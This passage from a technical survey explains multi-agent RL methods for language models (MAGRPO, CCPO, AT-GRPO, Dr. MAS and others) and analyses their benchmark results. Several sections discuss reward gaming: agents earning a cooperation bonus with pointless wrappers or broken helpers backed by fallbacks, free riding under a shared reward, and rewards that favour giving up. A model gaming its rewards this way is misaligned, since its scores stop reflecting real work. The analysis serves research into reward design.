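A team of models with a shared reward has the same credit-assignment problem as a single search agent that takes many steps. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended GRPO to cooperating models and called the method MAGRPO. (They are not the team behind Dr. GRPO.) Their experiments use pairs of small models that work in parallel and cannot read each other's text while writing.

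### Separate views and one reward

Liu and colleagues describe the team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of teamwork under limited information. At each turn, every agent receives its own prompt, and all agents respond at the same time. The environment, which may include a user, a test program or another model, returns one reward for the combined responses and gives each agent a new prompt. An agent can base its response only on the prompts it has received and its own earlier responses. Training aims to maximise the expected total reward over all turns.

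They chose a shared reward because separate rewards can keep a team from reaching its best result. In an example from their appendix, two agents each choose between actions A and B. The table shows the value of each joint result and, in brackets, one way to divide it between agent 1 and agent 2.

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 10 (5, 5) | 7 (1, 6) |
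| Agent 1 chooses B | 7 (6, 1) | 0 (0, 0) |

If each agent earns only its own share, agent 1 can raise its share from 5 to 6 by switching from A to B while agent 2 stays with A, but the total falls from 10 to 7. Neither agent can then gain by switching alone. If both earn the total instead, neither has a reason to switch away from the choices that total 10. Some ways of dividing the reward avoid the problem, but they are harder to find with more agents and longer tasks. Even with a shared reward, a team can get stuck at a worse result when improving it would require both agents to change at once.

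### From joint rollouts to separate updates

A round of MAGRPO goes as follows.

1. The training program draws a task and writes a prompt for each agent.
2. Each agent produces G responses. The program combines the first response of one agent with the first of the other, the second with the second, and so on, which gives G joint rollouts.
3. The grader scores each combination. If the task has more turns, each agent receives feedback and writes again.
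4. For each turn, the program adds up the rewards from that turn to the end of the rollout and subtracts the group's average of these sums to get the advantage.
5. Each agent's parameters change in proportion to advantage × ∇ log π(its own response | what it has seen).

Both agents get the same advantage, but each update trains only that agent's parameters on its own text. After training, the agents can run separately, without a coordinator.

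Like Dr. GRPO, MAGRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. It also leaves out the clip. The algorithm sets the drift penalty to zero, but the listed settings for the writing tasks give it a weight of 0.02. From the second turn on, the replays have diverged, so a good revision of a poor draft can still score below the group's average.

### Writing to a formula

In the writing experiments, two copies of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model each wrote part of a text in a single turn. Given a Reddit post, one wrote a short summary and the other a detailed one. Given a scientific abstract, they wrote the paper's introduction, with one covering the background and the other the method.

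The reward combined three simple measures. Structure compared the lengths and vocabularies of the two texts. For example, the detailed summary earned full marks for length if it was 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the short one. Consistency measured how much the words of the two texts overlapped, and coherence counted how many kinds of transition words appeared, such as those that signal a contrast or an example. The table gives the total reward as a percentage of the maximum, and the writing speed on the Reddit task.

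| Method | Reddit summaries | Introductions | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained 4-billion-parameter model | 36.7 | 44.9 | 64 |
| Untrained pair, in parallel | 23.2 | 59.6 | 186 |
| Untrained pair, one after the other | 21.7 | 87.7 | 99 |
| Untrained pair, one round of discussion | 22.3 | 76.6 | 100 |
| Pair trained with MAGRPO, in parallel | 94.5 | 93.1 | 202 |

The trained pair was about three times as fast as the single model, but the untrained parallel pair was nearly as fast, so the speed came from working in parallel. On the Reddit task, training mostly taught the models how long to make their texts. The untrained parallel pair already scored 98.3 on consistency, but only 25.9 on structure, which training raised to 98.7. The untrained models had no information about which length ratio the grader rewarded. On the introductions task, the grader rewarded two texts of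 similar length, which two copies of the same model tend to write anyway, and an untrained pair working in sequence scored within six points of the trained pair.

None of the three measures compares the text with its source. Two texts of suitable length about an unrelated subject could get the highest score, and Liu and colleagues report no separate check of accuracy. These experiments show that two agents can learn to coordinate without communicating when a formula scores their work, but they are weak evidence that the agents wrote better summaries.

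### A helper function written blind

Coding gives a firmer test because a program can run the generated code. Two copies of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder received the same programming problem. One copy, the helper, wrote an auxiliary function, and the other, the main agent, wrote the required function, which could call the helper's. In the one-turn version, the main agent had to guess what the helper's function would do.

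The reward had four levels, and a level counted only if the code had met the requirements of those before it:

- both functions exist and return something;
- the combined code is valid Python;
- it passes the unit tests, with partial credit for passing some of them;
- the main function calls the helper's function, with an extra bonus if it does more than pass on the result.

The problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. Some, such as finding the length of a string, are too simple to divide, and the main agent could earn the call bonus on them by writing a pointless wrapper. Liu and colleagues found that such problems made training unstable. They built a second set, CoopHumanEval, from problems that two agents can divide. The table gives the percentage of tests passed and the cooperation score.

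| Method | HumanEval tests | CoopHumanEval tests | Cooperation (HumanEval, CoopHumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter model, untrained | 64.8 | 63.4 | – |
| The same model trained with GRPO | 65.6 | 66.7 | – |
| Untrained pair, in parallel | 42.5 | 40.1 | 22.7, 24.0 |
| Untrained pair, main agent sees the helper's function | 56.4 | 55.2 | 35.1, 35.2 |
| MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 | 83.4, 83.7 |
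| MAGRPO, two turns with feedback | 68.4 | 75.0 | 84.9, 86.3 |

Training clearly taught the pair to fit its functions together, but it is less certain whether two trained agents beat one. The fairest comparison is between one-turn MAGRPO and the single model trained with GRPO, because neither received feedback. The pair did worse on HumanEval and better on CoopHumanEval, a benchmark designed to suit cooperation. Many of the published pass rates on CoopHumanEval are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a test set of only about 16 problems.

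The two-turn version received feedback that the single model did not. Liu and colleagues describe this feedback in one place as error reports from a syntax check and from running the code, and in another as edits suggested by Claude Sonnet 4, which saw example tests. The feedback mattered, because agents that revised without it did about as well on the second turn as on the first.

Repeated attempts helped the trained pair less than they helped the untrained single model. With three attempts per HumanEval problem, the single model solved 67.7% and the one-turn pair 64.8%. With ten attempts, the single model reached 83.9% and the pair 71.0%. A likely reason is that the pair's attempts had become more alike, which would match the narrowing of methods that researchers have seen in single-agent training.

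The pairs settled into four ways of working together:

- **Fallback:** the main function tries the helper's function and, if it crashes, runs its own complete solution.
- **Decorator:** the helper's function does the core work, and the main function handles special cases or formats the result.
- **Coordinator:** the main function divides the problem, for example by calling the helper's function on each character of a string.
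- **Strategy filter:** the helper's function checks a condition, such as whether a number is prime, and the main function acts on the answer.

Coordinating and filtering divided the work most efficiently, but they failed whenever the helper's function was wrong. The main agent usually used the safer fallback or decorator strategy. In one published example, the helper's function crashes when it compares a number with text, and the main function catches the error and solves the problem itself.

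Liu and colleagues list two limitations besides the small models and short tasks. Both agents did similar work, so the study did not test teams whose members have different abilities. The simple reward also gives a narrow signal, which makes reward hacking more likely.

### How a shared reward pays an idle agent

The fallback example shows a weakness of any shared reward. Suppose a helper and a main agent run four replays, and the reward is 1 if the program works and 0 otherwise. If the main agent's backup solution passes the tests, the helper can get a positive advantage even though its function crashed.

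| Replay | Helper's function | Main function | Shared reward | Advantage of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | Solves the whole problem | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Correct | Contains an error | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Empty | Contains an error | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Correct | Solves the whole problem | 1 | +0.5 |

In replay 1, the helper contributed nothing but received the same +0.5 as the agent that solved the task. Over all four replays, the changes to the probability of the empty function cancel out, as do those for the correct one, so training neither encourages nor discourages idleness here. If the group had contained only replays 1 and 2, the update would have made the empty function more likely and the correct one less likely. As the main agent gets better at working alone, the reward depends less on the helper, and the helper has less to learn from.

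Researchers call this free riding. MAGRPO's reward partly discourages it by requiring the helper's function to exist and giving a bonus when the main function calls it. But the main function appears to earn the bonus even if the function it calls is broken and it relies on a fallback instead.

The direct evidence that language models learn to free ride in this way is weaker than the argument that they would. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, studied pairs in which a Thinker writes reasoning about a maths problem and a Solver uses it to give the answer. In some pairs, the Solver did better alone than with the Thinker's help, yet a shared reward would still give both the same reward. This shows that an agent can be rewarded even when it is useless or harmful, but not that training made it so. Training with a shared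 reward also lowered one pair's score on AMC23, a set of competition problems, from 32.5% to 20%, but this is a single run on a small test, and free riding is only one possible explanation.

### Subtracting what the Solver could do alone

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization (CCPO). For each joint rollout, the Solver also answers the question without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit is

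Δ = reward of the pair − reward of the Solver alone

When the reward for an answer is either 0 or 1, the Thinker earns 1 if the pair succeeds where the Solver alone fails, −1 if the pair fails where the Solver alone succeeds, and 0 if its text doesn't change the result. The same rule would give the helper 0 in replay 1 above. Without the Solver there would be no answer to grade, so the Solver's reward combines the results with and without the Thinker.

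Li and colleagues' theory gives only limited support for using the solo result as the Thinker's baseline. They prove that it can serve as a baseline, since it does not depend on what the Thinker wrote, and that subtracting it can make the update less noisy than using the raw reward. But GRPO already subtracts the group's average reward. All rollouts in a group start from the same question, so if each has its own solo attempt, the chance variation in that attempt is unrelated to the quality of the Thinker's text, and subtracting it adds noise. If they all use the same solo result, it cancels when the group average is subtracted. Li and colleagues adjust the credit further before the update, which may change this, and they say that the reduction in noise depends on the task.

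The table shows the accuracy on MATH500 of four models trained with GRPO on 7,500 maths problems, once with a shared reward and once with CCPO. MATH500 is a test of 500 similar problems. The last column shows the accuracy of the pair trained with CCPO when the Thinker is removed.

| Model | Shared reward | CCPO | CCPO, Solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 60.0 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
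| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.8 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75.4 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3 base model, 4 billion | 78.0 | 79.4 | not reported |

CCPO gained between 1.0 and 2.2 points. Each figure comes from one run, and on a test of this size, chance gives a single score a standard error of about two points. On other maths tests, CCPO scored higher in nine comparisons and lower in five. Its solo attempts also required more computation. When Li and colleagues replaced GRPO with GSPO, a variant that applies the clipped ratio to a whole response, CCPO lowered the MATH500 score of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model from 87.0% to 84.4%.

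The last column shows that for Llama and the larger Qwen2.5 model, the Solver trained with CCPO did slightly better alone than the whole pair trained with a shared reward. Much of the gain may therefore come from a better Solver, whose reward included its solo results. The Thinker still added 1.4 to 4.6 points. Without a solo test of the Solvers trained with a shared reward, though, we can't tell whether CCPO made the Thinker contribute more.

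### Credit from later messages

Even if credit were divided perfectly among the agents, every token in an agent's response would still get the same advantage. *MAS-OPD* (2026) criticises rewards for single roles or turns on similar grounds, and adds that they depend on rules written for each task. A conversation between agents often contains more detailed feedback, since one agent may point out which line of an earlier message was wrong.

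Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation*, use these messages in a method called OPSD4MAS. Their team consists of a Solver and a Verifier that take turns on a maths problem. An external language model reads up to four responses that follow the one being trained and extracts separate facts, such as corrections and warnings. The training program then computes, for each token of the earlier response,

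credit = log π(token | context, facts) − log π(token | context)

Both probabilities come from the agent's own policy. Suppose a token in a false calculation has a probability of 0.30, which drops to 0.03 once the correction is in the prompt. The credit is log(0.03/0.30), or about −2.3, so the update makes the token less likely. A token that the facts make more probable gets positive credit. The program adds this update to the ordinary GRPO update and gradually reduces the added update's weight during training. After training, the agents work without the facts or the external model.

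Agents also tell each other things that are false, so the facts have to pass two filters. For the first, the external model judges whether each rollout on the same question followed the fact (+1), violated it (−1) or had nothing to do with it (0). The score is

Σ (advantage × judgement) / Σ (|advantage| × |judgement|)

which is high if the rollouts that followed the fact did well and those that violated it did badly. The second filter removes one fact at a time and measures how the probabilities of the response's tokens change. A fact passes if it mostly makes the tokens of a successful response more likely, or those of a failed response less likely.

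In one published case, a Solver claimed a formula for a sequence, but the formula gave the wrong first term. The first filter gave the claim the highest possible score, but the second rejected it. Both filters kept a correction stating that 13 × 163 is 2,119, not 2,123, and that 2,123 is 11 × 193.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters and compared them with Dr. MAS, a form of GRPO that gives each role its own baseline. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, accuracy rose from 55.5% to 64.3%, and the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts rose by 9.5 percentage points. They also used three competition benchmarks to test what each stage of processing adds.

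| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 49.6% |
| GRPO and the unprocessed later messages | 33.2% |
| GRPO and the extracted facts | 42.6% |
| GRPO and the facts that pass the first filter | 43.0% |
| GRPO and the facts that pass both filters | 64.9% |

Unprocessed messages did serious harm. Nearly all the benefit depended on the second filter, which checks each fact against the outcome of the response. This check also limits the method, because no fact can pass it in a silent group.

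The gains are much larger than CCPO's, although the two methods have not been tested on the same task. They were measured with one model size and only on maths. The external model may also add its own corrections while extracting facts, in which case the agents learn partly from that model. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether each agent contributed more, so their results show that more detailed credit improves accuracy but not whether it stops free riding.

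### Larger teams without a coordinator

As the number of agents grows, each one contributes less to the result. In *DecArena*, Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues (2026) built networks of 10 to 1,000 agents in which each agent can message only its neighbours and has no map of the network. One agent receives a task that requires at most a few software tools, each owned by a single agent. A tool's output depends on a secret key, so the agents have to pass requests along until they reach the tool's owner.

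All agents used copies of one policy, a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues first trained it to imitate successful rollouts and then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with groups of eight. Every decision by every agent in a rollout got that rollout's advantage. They also tried self-distillation in place of GRPO, where a copy of the policy was given the owners and the shortest routes and provided training targets for the situations the agents reached. They trained only on networks of 10 and 50 agents but also tested on larger ones.

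| Training | Tasks completed | Collaboration score | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.8% | 48.0 | 36.3 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 0.5% | 46.8 | 56.6 |
| Imitation, then self-distillation | 5.7% | 46.9 | 56.4 |

GRPO trained the agents to use messages more sparingly but did not make them better at the task. Models with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters showed the same pattern. One reason may be that the agents so rarely succeeded. At a completion rate of 0.8%, about 94% of groups of eight attempts would contain no completed task.

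The training reward gave partial credit for correct tool outputs, but its treatment of failed searches may have made the problem worse. The paper gives two different formulas for the reward. In one, the share of correct outputs multiplies a score for collaboration and efficiency, so rollouts with no correct output all earn zero, and GRPO learns nothing from comparing them. The other subtracts 0.01 for each visit to an agent. A search that fails after 30 visits then earns −0.30 or less, while giving up at once loses only 0.01, so GRPO would reinforce giving up.

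The crude rule of having every agent pass each request to all its neighbours worked far better than any of this training. With it, even an untrained model with 0.8 billion parameters completed 15.7% of the tasks. Cheng and colleagues regarded this flooding as wasteful, so they kept it out of the examples for imitation and designed the reward to discourage it. The trained agents therefore had little chance of discovering it.

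## Teams whose members have different roles

The agents in MAGRPO's pairs did similar work. Many practical teams instead follow a fixed workflow in which each member has its own job. For example, one model plans, another writes code, and a third tests it, and each reads what the others produce. Ordinary GRPO works poorly for these teams because it compares responses to different prompts and measures all the agents against one average. AT-GRPO corrects the first problem and Dr. MAS the second.

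### Prompts that differ by role and turn

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed AT-GRPO in *Stronger-MAS*, which they presented at ICLR 2026. In one of their teams, a coder and a tester read the same programming problem. The coder writes a program, and the tester writes a test consisting of an input and the expected output. If the program's output doesn't match the expected output, both agents receive a record of the mismatch and revise their work. They stop when the outputs match or after four turns.

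As in MAGRPO, the replays diverge after the first turn, because the coder's prompt then contains its own earlier draft and the tester's work. Suppose the first draft passes 90% of the hidden tests in replay A and 10% in replay B. In the second turn, the coder in replay A changes nothing and stays at 90%, while the coder in replay B repairs much of its program and reaches 60%. If GRPO compares these two revisions, it gives replay B's coder a negative advantage despite the improvement, and replay A's coder a positive one for changing nothing.

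Comparing only responses to identical prompts would be fair, but after the first turn no two replays are likely to share a prompt. Each later response would be alone in its group, with nothing to compare it with.

### How AT-GRPO forms its groups

AT-GRPO creates comparable responses by branching at every turn.

1. The agent whose turn it is writes four candidate responses to the same prompt.
2. The training program scores the candidates and computes their advantages within this group of four.
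3. The candidate with the highest reward becomes the agent's actual move. The program keeps all four for training.
4. The next agent receives a prompt that includes this move and writes four candidates of its own. This continues until the task is finished or the turns run out.
5. The program updates each model on the groups from the roles that it plays.

In AT-GRPO, each group contains four responses by one agent to the same prompt at the same turn. The method follows only one sequence of turns per task, but it generates about as many responses as four complete replays would.

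An agent's reward is

α × team reward + the agent's own reward

with α = 1 in all the experiments. For the coder and tester, the team reward is the share of hidden tests that the program passes. The coder's own reward depends mostly on the same share, with small bonuses for code that compiles and runs. The tester's own reward depends on whether a correct reference program passes its tests.

As the algorithm is written, the tester can't learn anything from the team reward. Its four candidates all respond to the same program, and the workflow continues from only one of them. All four get the same team reward, so it cancels out when they are compared. The tester therefore learns only from its own reward, and a reference program can pass an easy test that exposes no errors as well as a demanding one. Zhao and colleagues also list a reward term for tests that catch deliberately planted errors.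 However, the tester's listed weights add up to 1.8, and their formula requires a total of 1, so it is unclear whether this term counted toward the reward.

Zhao and colleagues prove that choosing the best candidate at each turn is optimal if the immediate reward ranks responses in the same order as their chances of eventual success. This is a strong assumption, and it can fail in Sokoban, where a push that puts one box on its target can block the way for another. The selection also gives later agents better input during training than they will get in use, when their teammates write only one response.

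### What the team and the grouping each contributed

The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-8B solved alone and in two-agent teams. The first three tasks are small Sudoku and Sokoban puzzles and Plan-Path, which involves finding a route across a grid with obstacles. The next three are coding tests, and the last three are maths competitions. The last two columns are for teams that share one model and teams in which each agent has its own.

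| Task | Single agent | Single agent, GRPO | Untrained team | Team, GRPO | AT-GRPO, shared model | AT-GRPO, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 48.0 | 54.0 | 72.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban | 9.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path | 12.0 | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 22.8 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS | 30.2 | 37.0 | 44.4 | 40.2 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
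| CodeContests | 15.8 | 12.1 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.0 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

On the puzzles, the AT-GRPO teams did far better than the single agent, but the single agent had to work out its moves in text, while the teams had a member that wrote and ran programs. During training, this member learned to write standard search algorithms, and its partner checked the output and gave the final list of moves. The gap is therefore partly due to the programming tool. Even without training, the team solved 71% of the Plan-Path tasks.

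Zhao and colleagues found better evidence for training the agents together in an experiment with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They first trained the two Plan-Path roles separately. The agents solved 11% and 14.5% of the tasks alone, and 16% when combined into a team. Joint training with AT-GRPO raised this to 96%. A team of the same size trained with ordinary GRPO reached 82%, so most of the gain came from joint training and the rest from AT-GRPO's new grouping.

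The grouping mattered far more on Sokoban, where the larger model's score rose from 30% with ordinary GRPO to at least 96%. The smaller model's score rose only from 1% to 11.5% at best. Zhao and colleagues tested whether AT-GRPO depended on detailed rewards, such as credit for a move that lies on a shortest path. With rewards only for success and correct format, the larger model's scores fell by four points on Plan-Path and three on Sokoban, and did not change on Sudoku.

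On coding and maths, ordinary GRPO made the 8-billion-parameter team worse than the untrained team on all six tests. AT-GRPO improved the team on all six, though sometimes by less than a point. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline under ordinary GRPO to the comparison of unlike prompts. This is plausible but can't fully explain the decline, because ordinary GRPO improved the smaller model's team on four of the same tests and lowered its score on only one.

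The team also took several turns on these problems, while the single agent answered once. Extra turns alone didn't help an untrained agent. When the smaller model revised its own answers without outside feedback, its score fell on all six tests, for example from 16.2% to 10.4% on APPS. *MAS-OPD* uses a similar control with training, in which a single agent learns through GRPO to revise its work over several turns.

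Larger teams showed no clear advantage over two-agent teams. Zhao and colleagues built teams of up to seven agents, in which a judge combined the answers of several reasoners and programmers. As the team grew, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 18.2% to 47.7% with AT-GRPO but levelled off at 34.1% with ordinary GRPO. The two-agent teams in the table, which used the same model but a different workflow, scored 50% and 57%.

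### How one average inflates an agent's updates

AT-GRPO changes how the training program collects rollouts. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps complete replays and a single final reward, and changes only the normalisation. In one of its teams, which answers questions by searching, a verifier decides whether the team has enough information. If the team needs more, the verifier calls a search agent. Otherwise, it calls an answer agent.

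Agents' rewards can be distributed differently even though every agent in a rollout gets the same reward, because agents act in different rollouts and different numbers of times. For example, if the verifier calls the search agent mainly when the team is struggling, most of the search agent's steps belong to rollouts that fail.

Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the whole group, and let μₖ and σₖ be the same quantities over the steps where agent k acts. A rollout that involves the agent three times counts three times. Before any clipping, one of the agent's steps contributes

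g = ((R − μ)/σ) × z

to the update, where R is the rollout's reward and z is the direction that makes the response more likely. The average squared size of g depends on the average of (R − μ)² over the agent's steps. Writing R − μ as (R − μₖ) + (μₖ − μ) and squaring gives three terms. The middle one averages to zero, because R − μₖ does, which leaves

average of (R − μ)² = σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²

The average squared size of the agent's gradient is therefore

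average of |z|² × (σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²)/σ² + Δₖ

where Δₖ is a correction for any correlation between the size of z and the reward. Feng and colleagues expect it to be small. The fraction exceeds 1 when the agent's average reward is far from the group's, or when its rewards vary more.

Suppose a question has eight rollouts, and seven succeed and one fails. The answer agent acts once in each rollout. The search agent acts three times in the failed rollout, once in one of the successful rollouts, and not at all in the other six. The group's mean reward is 0.875, and the standard deviation is 0.331.

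| Agent | Rewards at its steps | Its mean and variance | Average squared advantage with the group's statistics | With its own statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 (seven times), 0 | 0.875, 0.109 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Search | 0 (three times), 1 | 0.25, 0.188 | 5.3 | 1.0 |

For the search agent, the fraction is (0.188 + 0.391)/0.109, or about 5.3, so its gradient is typically √5.3 ≈ 2.3 times as large as it would otherwise be. Its advantage is −2.65 for each step in the failed rollout but only +0.38 for the step in the successful one. On balance, the update therefore lowers the probability of what the search agent wrote, even though the verifier decided when to call it.

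Dr. MAS replaces μ and σ with μₖ and σₖ, the mean and standard deviation of agent k's own rewards. The search agent's advantages become −0.58 three times and +1.73 once. They now sum to zero, and the fraction becomes exactly 1.

A drawback is that if the search agent had acted only in the failed rollout, all its rewards would be equal and it would learn nothing from the group. Dr. MAS still divides by a standard deviation, so it can also magnify trivial differences between rewards, as happened with the prediction bonus in the household simulation.

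Feng and colleagues prove that the gradient grows without limit if the fraction does. But with a fixed group size, the fraction is at most N − 1, because no advantage in a group of N rollouts can exceed √(N − 1) in size. Their search experiments used groups of five, so the fraction could at most double the typical gradient. (The limit is higher if the software pools steps instead of rollouts.) The mismatch may therefore start the trouble, but very large gradients also require z to grow. Deng and colleagues' work on single search agents suggests that z could grow because updates that lower the policy's confidence make the next corrections larger.

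### Stability and scores with separate baselines

Under ordinary GRPO, the gradients did spike sharply during training, most of all for the search agent. The worst case was a team of three separate Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters each. The search agent's gradient norm, which measures the update's size, rose above 80, and then the software could no longer compute it. The team stopped calling the search agent. Dr. MAS kept the gradients of all three agents low, and the team continued to search.

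The maths team had a solver and a verifier that could ask for one more attempt. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over six maths benchmarks or seven question-answering benchmarks, with 16 attempts per question.

| Task and model | Agents' models | Single agent, GRPO | Team, GRPO | Team, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | shared | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | separate | 55.9 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
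| Maths, Qwen3-8B | shared | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | separate | 56.6 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | shared | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | separate | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | shared | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | separate | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Dr. MAS scored higher than ordinary GRPO in all eight settings. The paper's headline gain of 15.2% on search is a relative improvement averaged over the four search settings. Most of it comes from the team that stopped searching. Without that team, the gain is about 4.8%, close to the 5.6% on maths. With the 7-billion-parameter model, three agents scored only 0.4 to 1.7 points higher on search questions than a single trained agent.

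Feng and colleagues tested the two parts of the change, separately and together, on the team that had failed. Giving each agent its own mean raised accuracy from 28.0% to 39.1%, giving each its own standard deviation raised it to 42.9%, and doing both raised it to 43.8%. Either part alone prevented most of the damage. Separate statistics also helped when they replaced GRPO with GSPO, raising the 3-billion-parameter search team from 34.0% to 37.1%.

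It is hard to say whether AT-GRPO or Dr. MAS is the better fix. With a shared Qwen3-8B model, Dr. MAS scored higher on all three maths tests that both papers report, including 54.8% against 50.0% on AIME 2024. With separate models, AT-GRPO led on AIME 2024 by 57.0% to 44.6%, and Dr. MAS led on the other two tests by 1.5 and 2.4 points. But the teams used different workflows and trained on different problems, so the algorithm may not explain the differences in scores. The methods also leave different problems unsolved. Dr. MAS still compares a first search query with a third one, and its single shared reward does nothing to discourage free riding. Feng and colleagues name credit assignment across agents and turns as a remaining source of instability.

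### One model for all roles or one for each

A model shared between roles learns from every role's data. Separate models can specialise, but each one trains only on its own role's data. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on how much the roles overlap. With their smaller model, separate coders and testers averaged about 2.4 points higher than a shared model on the three coding tests. The shared model did better on OlympiadBench (39.6% against 35.2%), where both agents have to reason about the same maths.

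The other results don't support a simple rule. With Zhao and colleagues' larger model, separate agents did better on both AIME tests, even though the maths roles overlap, but AIME is so small that a seven-point lead amounts to two problems. In Feng and colleagues' maths experiments, separate models were ahead with 4 billion parameters and behind with 8 billion. On search, they were slightly ahead at both sizes, as long as each agent had its own baseline.

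Separate models become different in training and are no longer interchangeable. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two trained models on Plan-Path, so that each played the other's role, the success rate fell from 96% to 6%. This drop may exaggerate how much each model had learned about its role. A model that has practised only writing programs might fail only because it no longer gives a list of moves in the required format.

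Feng and colleagues' software keeps only the active model in the processors' memory, and training three separate models on search took only about an hour longer than training a shared one (26 hours against 25 for the larger model). Separate models can also differ in size. A team with a 7-billion-parameter verifier and 3-billion-parameter search and answer agents performed almost as well as one with three large models, at an estimated 42% lower running cost.

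### When a team learns faster than one model

The experiments so far compare final scores. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, Su and Wu (2026) ask how many training examples a team needs compared with a single model. In their analysis, a single model with d trainable parameters writes a whole response. In a team, K agents each write one segment in order, and agent i has dᵢ trainable parameters. The team's reward is the average of the segment scores.

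Su and Wu derive upper limits on the number of examples needed to come within ε of the best achievable reward with high probability. Apart from constants and logarithmic terms, the limits are:

- **one model:** d/ε²;
- **a team with independent subtasks:** (largest dᵢ)/ε²;
- **a team with dependent subtasks:** K² × (sum of all dᵢ)/ε².

Subtasks are independent if the score for each segment depends only on that segment and the original prompt. All the agents can then learn from the same examples at once, so the hardest subtask determines how many examples are needed. If the score also depends on earlier segments, errors carry over from one agent to the next. Each agent then has to be accurate to within ε/K, and because the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of this tolerance, it increases by the factor K².

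For a team of three, the limits relative to a single model are as follows.

| Size of each agent | Independent subtasks | Dependent subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the single model | 1/3 | 9 |
| Same as the single model | 1 | 27 |

The guaranteed advantage comes from dividing a task into independent parts and giving each part to a smaller learner. With dependent subtasks, the team's limit is lower only if K² × (sum of all dᵢ) is less than d, so three agents must together have less than a ninth of the single model's trainable parameters. Su and Wu present this as the exact condition for a team to learn faster. This claim is too strong, because they compare upper limits, and a team may need far fewer examples than its limit.

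Designers can also score subtasks as if they were independent when they are not, for example by rewarding a tester without regard to the program. Su and Wu measure the resulting error by α, the largest possible difference between the simplified reward and the real one (unrelated to the weight α in AT-GRPO). The simplified reward can overrate a poor policy by α and underrate the best one by α, so their guarantee requires ε to be greater than 2α. The team keeps its advantage if, ignoring logarithms,

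(largest dᵢ)/d ≤ (1 − 2α/ε)²

If ε is 0.1 and α is 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.36, so the largest agent may have at most 36% of the single model's trainable parameters. If α is 0.05, there is no guarantee.

The results of Su and Wu's experiments went in the direction the theory predicts. The experiments used small artificial prediction tasks and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Teams learned faster than a single model when each agent had a separate question to answer. The single model learned faster when one agent had to think through a problem and another had to solve it. In both cases, the difference grew with the number of agents.

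Differences in setup may explain why these results seem to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' success on Plan-Path, where the subtasks were clearly dependent and each role could have a full-sized model. The theory compares learners that can produce the same responses, but Zhao and colleagues' team could run programs and the single agent couldn't. The theory also assumes that the learner finds the best policy for its training examples and that these examples come from a fixed distribution. The distribution isn't fixed when agents train together, a case Su and Wu leave to future work.

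## A lead agent that hands work to helpers

In hierarchical delegation, a lead agent decides who does what during the task, whereas in a fixed workflow the designer decides this in advance. The lead breaks up the question, writes instructions for one or more helpers, reads their reports and writes the final answer. The search team trained with Dr. MAS already had a verifier that chose whether to search again, but a lead also decides what each helper should do.

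This freedom makes it harder to form groups for GRPO. The lead may call a helper once in one replay and six times in the next, so the number of helper runs varies between replays. The helpers also work on separate tasks in separate conversations, so their runs may have little in common. Finally, the value of a helper's report depends on how the lead uses it. The lead may receive an accurate report and still answer wrongly, or ignore a useless report and answer correctly.

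Developers have dealt with this in two ways. M-GRPO trains the lead and the helper together, each with its own reward. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trains only the lead and keeps the helpers fixed.

### Separate rewards for lead and helper

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, introduced M-GRPO for teams that answer questions by searching the web. The lead can call a reasoning tool for logical and mathematical problems. The helper can search the web and open pages, and it may take many steps before it reports back. The rewards are:

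- **lead:** 0.1 × valid format + 0.9 × correct final answer;
- **helper, for each call:** 0.1 × valid format + 0.4 × correct final answer by the lead + 0.5 × grade from a judge.

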